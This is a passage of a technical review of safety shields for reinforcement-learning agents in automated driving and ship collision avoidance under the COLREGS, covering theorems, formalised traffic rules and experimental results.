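| Shield with penalty | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |

On recorded traffic, the shield raised the goal-reaching rate by almost 10 points. In SUMO it lowered the rate by 19 points, although the penalty recovered most of that loss. The paper's conclusion that the shield does not lower the goal-reaching rate therefore holds only for the recordings.

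The penalty also helps with a weakness of the 2020 motorway agents, which drove recklessly without the shield. When Wang switched off the shield on the highD dataset, the agent trained with the penalty collided in 4.3% of scenarios, compared with 29.3% for the agent trained without it.

The barrier method looks only one time step ahead and assumes that the cars in front stay in their lanes and brake as hard as they can. This assumption becomes unsafe over longer horizons because a car may change lanes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff replaced it with set-based prediction. Their agent proposes a two-second sequence of control inputs. The shield predicts where the other vehicles could be, computes everywhere the ego vehicle could go without touching those areas, and keeps only the corridors that end in an invariably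 safe set. It then finds the trajectory within such a corridor that is closest to the agent's proposal, solving first for motion along the road and then for motion across it.

Wang and Althoff tested both shields with random actions, which is a hard test because the agent contributes no skill. The barrier method led to a larger share of unsafe outcomes as the planning horizon grew, while the new method led to none. During training, the shielded agent caused no collisions and learned much faster than the baseline agent, which almost always crashed or left the road in the first third of training.

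The shield took 473 milliseconds on average to check a plan, including 185 milliseconds for prediction. The car was meant to replan every 400 milliseconds, so the prototype was slightly too slow to run in real time. The researchers expect that removing the Python parts of the program would make it faster. They also had to drop about one in six of their 2,816 scenarios because the shield could find no safe plan from the starting state.

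### When a shield costs nothing

A shield does not have to reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved this for a "perfect" filter. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which an agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of $\Omega^*$. If the agent starts inside this set, rewards are bounded and the rules of the environment do not change over time, then a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy:

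$$V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s)\ge V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon .$$

Here $V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}$ is the expected reward of the learned policy when it runs with the filter, and $V^{*}_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest expected reward of any policy that never violates the safety requirement. With enough training, the agent can therefore reach this maximum even if it receives no information about the filter during training.

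In the proof, every action in the filtered environment has the same effect as some safe action in the original one, and a perfect filter leaves every safe action available. The best result is therefore the same in both environments. In tests with a simulated robot car among fixed obstacles, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations with their stricter filter, and rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agents.

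The intersection shield does not meet the theorem's main condition because it treats a state as safe only if the vehicle can avoid a collision by braking in its lane or clearing the intersection. It therefore also rejects safe actions that would require a different escape manoeuvre. A better search for fail-safe plans could let the shield accept some of these actions.

The theorem compares the agent with the best policy that meets the given definition of safety. That definition forbids the car to enter a zone that another car could reach, regardless of which car has priority, so even a perfect filter would make the car wait. The researchers would have to change the definition to recover the part of the loss that comes from ignoring right of way.

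### Recent projection methods and hardware tests

The group has continued to work on action projection, though not for cars at intersections. Markgraf and colleagues proved that building the projection into the policy and treating it as part of the environment lead to the same optimal value, though the agents may learn differently in practice. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) adapts projection to agents that learn by differentiating through a simulator. It also adapts a related method that pulls actions towards the centre of the safe set, and tests both on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system.

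Krasowski reports that a projection shield based on reachability analysis also ran in real time on a physical vehicle, an F1TENTH model racing car about a tenth of full size. The car had to avoid static obstacles, a much easier task than crossing an intersection with moving traffic. For urban driving, she proposed EDGAR, a full-size autonomous research vehicle, as a future test platform.

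## Avoiding collisions at sea by obeying traffic rules

For ships, Krasowski and Althoff defined an action as safe if it complies with a formalised version of the COLREGS, the 1972 international convention on preventing collisions at sea. The open sea has no lanes, and a large ship needs a long time to change course, so two ships avoid each other reliably only if both know which of them has to turn.

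### Who gives way

In most encounters the COLREGS make one ship the give-way vessel and the other the stand-on vessel. The give-way vessel must keep clear, with a turn large enough for the other crew to notice. The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed so that the other can plan around it. Ships with engines can meet in three ways:

- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side gives way by turning to starboard.
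- **Head-on:** both ships give way by turning to starboard.
- **Overtaking:** the faster ship, coming from behind, gives way and may pass on either side.

If the give-way vessel fails to act, the stand-on vessel must eventually make a last-minute manoeuvre of its own.

A shield needs numbers, but the convention relies on terms such as "ample time" and "readily apparent". Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* that these terms have no numerical definition.

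### Turning the rules into formulas

Krasowski and Althoff (2021), in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, supplied those numbers. They used metric temporal logic, in which $G$ means "at every moment" and $F$ means "at some moment". A subscript limits the operator to an interval, given here in seconds from now. With their parameter values, the rule for the give-way vessel in a crossing is

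$$G\Big(\big(\neg\text{crossing}\wedge G_{[10,60]}\,\text{crossing}\big)\Rightarrow\big(F_{[0,120]}\,\text{turn}\wedge F_{[60,180]}\,\neg\text{crossing}\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a ship is not in a crossing encounter now, but will be in one from 10 seconds from now until at least the 60-second mark. The ship must then turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 120 seconds, and the encounter must be over at some moment between 60 and 180 seconds from now. This rule applies throughout the voyage.

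An encounter counts as a crossing if the other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of the ego vessel's bow, points towards the ego vessel's left, and is on a collision course with it. Two ships are on a collision course if they would come too close within 420 seconds at their present course and speed. Two ships sailing towards the same point at right angles, each at 15 knots (7.7 m/s), first meet this condition when they are about 4.5 km apart.

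Krasowski and Althoff checked the formulas on radio position reports from 1,298 vessels in three areas off the US coast in January 2019. On average, 98% of the vessels obeyed every rule. But an "if–then" formula also counts as satisfied when its condition never arises, and ships on the open sea usually have room to stay far apart. The result suggests that the formulas do not classify normal traffic as rule-breaking, but it does not measure how often ships give way correctly when they have to.

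### How the shield finds lawful actions

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a shield on a revised version of these formulas. The agent steers a simulated container ship 175 metres long and combines one of seven accelerations with one of seven turning rates. A statechart, which is a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, determines its options:

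| Situation | Actions open to the agent |
|---|---|
| No collision course | All regular actions |
| Ego vessel stands on | Keep course and speed |
| Ego vessel gives way (one mode per encounter type) | Turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Emergency | The emergency controller's manoeuvre |

The emergency rule takes precedence over the others, and the give-way rules take precedence over the stand-on rule.

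When the ego vessel has to give way, the shield searches for manoeuvres made of 40-second segments. It starts with turns in the required direction that change the heading by at least 20 degrees within the first segment. A manoeuvre is verified if the two vessels stay clear of each other throughout, with a safety margin around the other vessel, and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If the first segment is not enough, the shield adds another, in which the ego vessel continues the turn, holds its speed or accelerates. The search stops when the shield finds a verified manoeuvre or reaches the limit of 200 seconds. The agent chooses among the verified turns and must then follow a verified continuation until the encounter is over.

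Suppose two 175-metre ships are sailing at 6 m/s on courses that cross at right angles. Each is 1,800 metres from the crossing point, and the ego vessel has the other ship to starboard. The shield requires them to pass more than 600 metres apart. If the ego vessel turns at 0.018 rad/s for one 40-second segment, its heading changes by 41 degrees and it passes behind the other ship at a distance of about 830 metres, so the shield accepts the turn. At 0.012 rad/s, the heading changes by only 27.5 degrees and the distance is about 560 metres, so the shield accepts the turn only if it continues for a second segment. The agent can therefore choose between a short, sharp turn and a longer, gentler one.

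These checks assume that the other ship keeps its course and speed, as the COLREGS require of it in a crossing or overtaking encounter. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should turn as well, so the assumption is cautious and makes the ego vessel turn further than necessary.

Set-based prediction comes in only to detect emergencies. If the other ship's predicted occupancy over the next 180 seconds overlaps the ego vessel's path straight ahead, the emergency controller takes over. It has three modes:

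- **Base:** steer for a point behind the other ship's stern.
- **Ahead:** if the other ship is coming almost straight at the ego vessel, turn 90 degrees, because steering for its stern would bring the two ships head-on. If the danger persists after a set distance, switch to the base mode.
- **Stern:** if the other ship is approaching from behind and still far away, speed up for a minute. The controller uses this mode only if set-based prediction confirms that it resolves the emergency.

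### What the theorems prove

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart represents the formalised rules and their order of priority, and that an agent restricted to the permitted actions complies with them. Neither theorem rules out collisions, although the controller prevented all of them in their tests. Krasowski and Althoff state that they cannot verify that the emergency manoeuvre minimises risk, because the COLREGS do not define how to minimise risk in an emergency or which states are safe indefinitely.

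The second theorem also does not guarantee that a permitted action always exists. The search for a give-way manoeuvre could fail, or an emergency could arise during the manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the parameters by hand to avoid such conflicts and left for future work a proof that the rules can always be satisfied.

The theorems rest on five assumptions:

1. The ships are on the open sea, with no fixed obstacles, traffic signs or traffic separation zones.
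2. There is exactly one other ship, and both ships have engines.
3. The ego vessel moves according to a simple model in which the controller sets its acceleration and turning rate directly. The model leaves out wind and waves.
4. The shield knows the other ship's current state without measurement error.
5. No collision avoidance rule applies at the start.

Even under these assumptions, the proof covers only the formulas, which may differ from the COLREGS. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at the ship classification company DNV, object to giving the stand-on rule the lowest priority. If a faster ship overtaking the ego vessel changes course and approaches from starboard, the statechart may treat the encounter as a crossing and make the ego vessel give way. Under Rule 13(d), a change of bearing does not turn an overtaking ship into a crossing one, so the faster ship still has to keep clear.

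The COLREGS also allow a stand-on vessel to act before it is obliged to. In an example from Pedersen and colleagues, the vessel may manoeuvre from seven minutes before the closest approach and must do so from five. The 2024 shield has no such intermediate stage, so a stand-on agent must hold its course until the three-minute emergency check finds an overlap.

### Why three ships can make the rules impossible to obey

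The restriction to two ships comes from the COLREGS. If a faster ship is overtaking the ego vessel while another approaches from starboard, the ego vessel must hold its course for the first and turn for the second. It cannot do both, and the COLREGS do not specify how to resolve the conflict, so a shield has no definite rule to verify.

Pedersen and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the ego vessel met one ship head-on while a second crossed from port. Turning to starboard for the first ship gave it the worst possible score on the stand-on rule for the second. When it sailed a full circle before turning, it passed every rule, two of them barely. It received a perfect score for standing on, although that rule requires a vessel to keep its course and speed.

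The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the COLREGS, has since adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, in effect from 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code is not mandatory, and ships that follow it must still comply with the binding conventions. The code therefore cannot remove the conflicting duties in the COLREGS. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

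### How sharply the other ship can turn

The emergency check depends on how far the other ship could depart from its present course. Krasowski and Althoff limit its acceleration in any direction to 0.045 m/s². Over 180 seconds, this allows a deviation of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.045\cdot 180^2\approx 729\text{ metres}.$$

A turning ship can exceed this limit, because turning is also a form of acceleration. A ship with speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ accelerates sideways at $v\omega$. At 7 m/s and 0.012 rad/s, one of the ego vessel's regular turning rates, this is 0.084 m/s², almost twice the limit. After a minute of such a turn, the ship is about 149 metres from where a straight course would have taken it, while the prediction allows for 81 metres. After three minutes, the ship is about 1,190 metres away, while the prediction allows for 729.

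Slower ships can exceed the limit too. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) simulate a 305-metre tanker that can turn at 0.0078 rad/s while sailing at 7.02 m/s, which requires a lateral acceleration of 0.055 m/s².

The 2024 paper calls for reachset conformance but neither reports a conformance test for the value of 0.045 nor justifies that value in its appendix. The shield may therefore detect the emergency too late if another ship turns sharply towards the ego vessel.

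### Results on constructed and recorded encounters

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic. A month of data from the three US areas contained only 49 that met the selection criteria, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 more, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The other ship in the constructed encounters sails almost straight and does not react, so these encounters hardly test the acceleration limit.

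The researchers compared the shielded agent with an unshielded baseline agent and an unshielded "rule-reward" agent, which has an added reward term to encourage compliance with the COLREGS. They trained each type with ten random seeds and also tested the two unshielded types with the shield added after training.

| Agent | Shield | Constructed: goal reached | Constructed: collisions | Recorded: goal reached | Recorded: collisions |
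|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 86.8% | 3.13% | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| Rule-reward | none | 90.7% | 2.85% | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Baseline | test only | 44.0% | 0% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Rule-reward | test only | 47.6% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Shielded | training and test | 86.3% | 0% | 78.2% | 0% |

With the shield on, no agent broke a rule. Without it, the agent rewarded for obeying the rules averaged 2.24 violations per constructed encounter, counting every time step in which it failed to hold its course and speed when required. The reward alone therefore fell far short of ensuring compliance.

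On the constructed encounters, the shielded agent reached its goal almost as often as the baseline agent and 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent. Its episodes averaged 647 seconds, compared with 544 for the rule-reward agent. The paper suggests that the shield makes the task harder because the agent often has to complete an avoidance manoeuvre before it can steer freely again.

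The loss is far smaller than the 19 to 46 points at the intersections, where the shield did not account for right of way. Clear rules about who goes first probably help, but a ship on the open sea also has much more room to go around other vessels.

The shielded agents' lack of collisions is strong evidence that the shield prevents them in the constructed encounters, where the ten rule-reward agents collided about 170 times in 6,000 test runs. The evidence from the recorded encounters is weak because the rule-reward agents collided only twice in 490 runs there (0.41%).

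Adding the shield only after training roughly halved the goal-reaching rate on the constructed encounters, whereas on the motorway this had worked at least about as well as training with it. Krasowski and Althoff attribute the drop to distribution shift, because the prescribed manoeuvres probably take the agent into states it rarely or never saw in training. On recorded traffic, adding the shield after training lowered the rate by only 4.8 points for the baseline agent and 2.3 for the rule-reward agent. Krasowski and Althoff consider those encounters less critical, and the emergency controller was active in only about 2% of time steps, compared with 10% on the constructed ones. An agent that will often have to give way should therefore train with the shield.

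### Reactive traffic and training on rule violations

To make simulated traffic more realistic, Krasowski and colleagues developed the Intelligent Sailing Model in January 2025. It uses a set of rules to place waypoints for a lawful manoeuvre and a controller to steer the ship along them, with no learning involved. They tested it in 4,049 critical scenarios, including the 2,000 constructed encounters and the 49 recorded ones from the 2024 study.

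When both ships used the model, they never collided and reached about 98% of their goals. When the other ship did not react, the model's container ship reached 97.0% of its goals but collided in 2.8% of the constructed encounters. No learning agent had a higher goal-reaching rate, although the agents faced only the test portion of the scenarios. In every collision, the model's ship was standing on while the other failed to give way. The model has no emergency manoeuvre and offers no guarantee.

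Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, tried to improve the agent's own behaviour. During training, an optimiser searches for rule-abiding movements of the other ship that make the current agent break a give-way rule. The agent then trains on these scenarios. The table compares this method with training on random scenarios and counts compliance only where a give-way rule applied.

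| Training scenarios | Compliance on random tests | Goal reached on random tests | Compliance on generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.3% | 75.1% | 35.9% |
| Generated violations | 89.2–90.0% | 44.3–46.7% | 71.7–73.3% |

The method improves compliance but does not guarantee it, and the agents reached far fewer goals. Müller and colleagues write that guaranteed compliance would still require a safeguard such as the 2024 shield. They add that extending this work to denser traffic would first require rules that more than two ships can satisfy.

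All these results come from simulation, and Müller and colleagues leave tests in real maritime environments to future work. However, Krasowski and Althoff cite a 2019 study in which Kufoalor and colleagues tested a predictive controller at sea with two other vessels.
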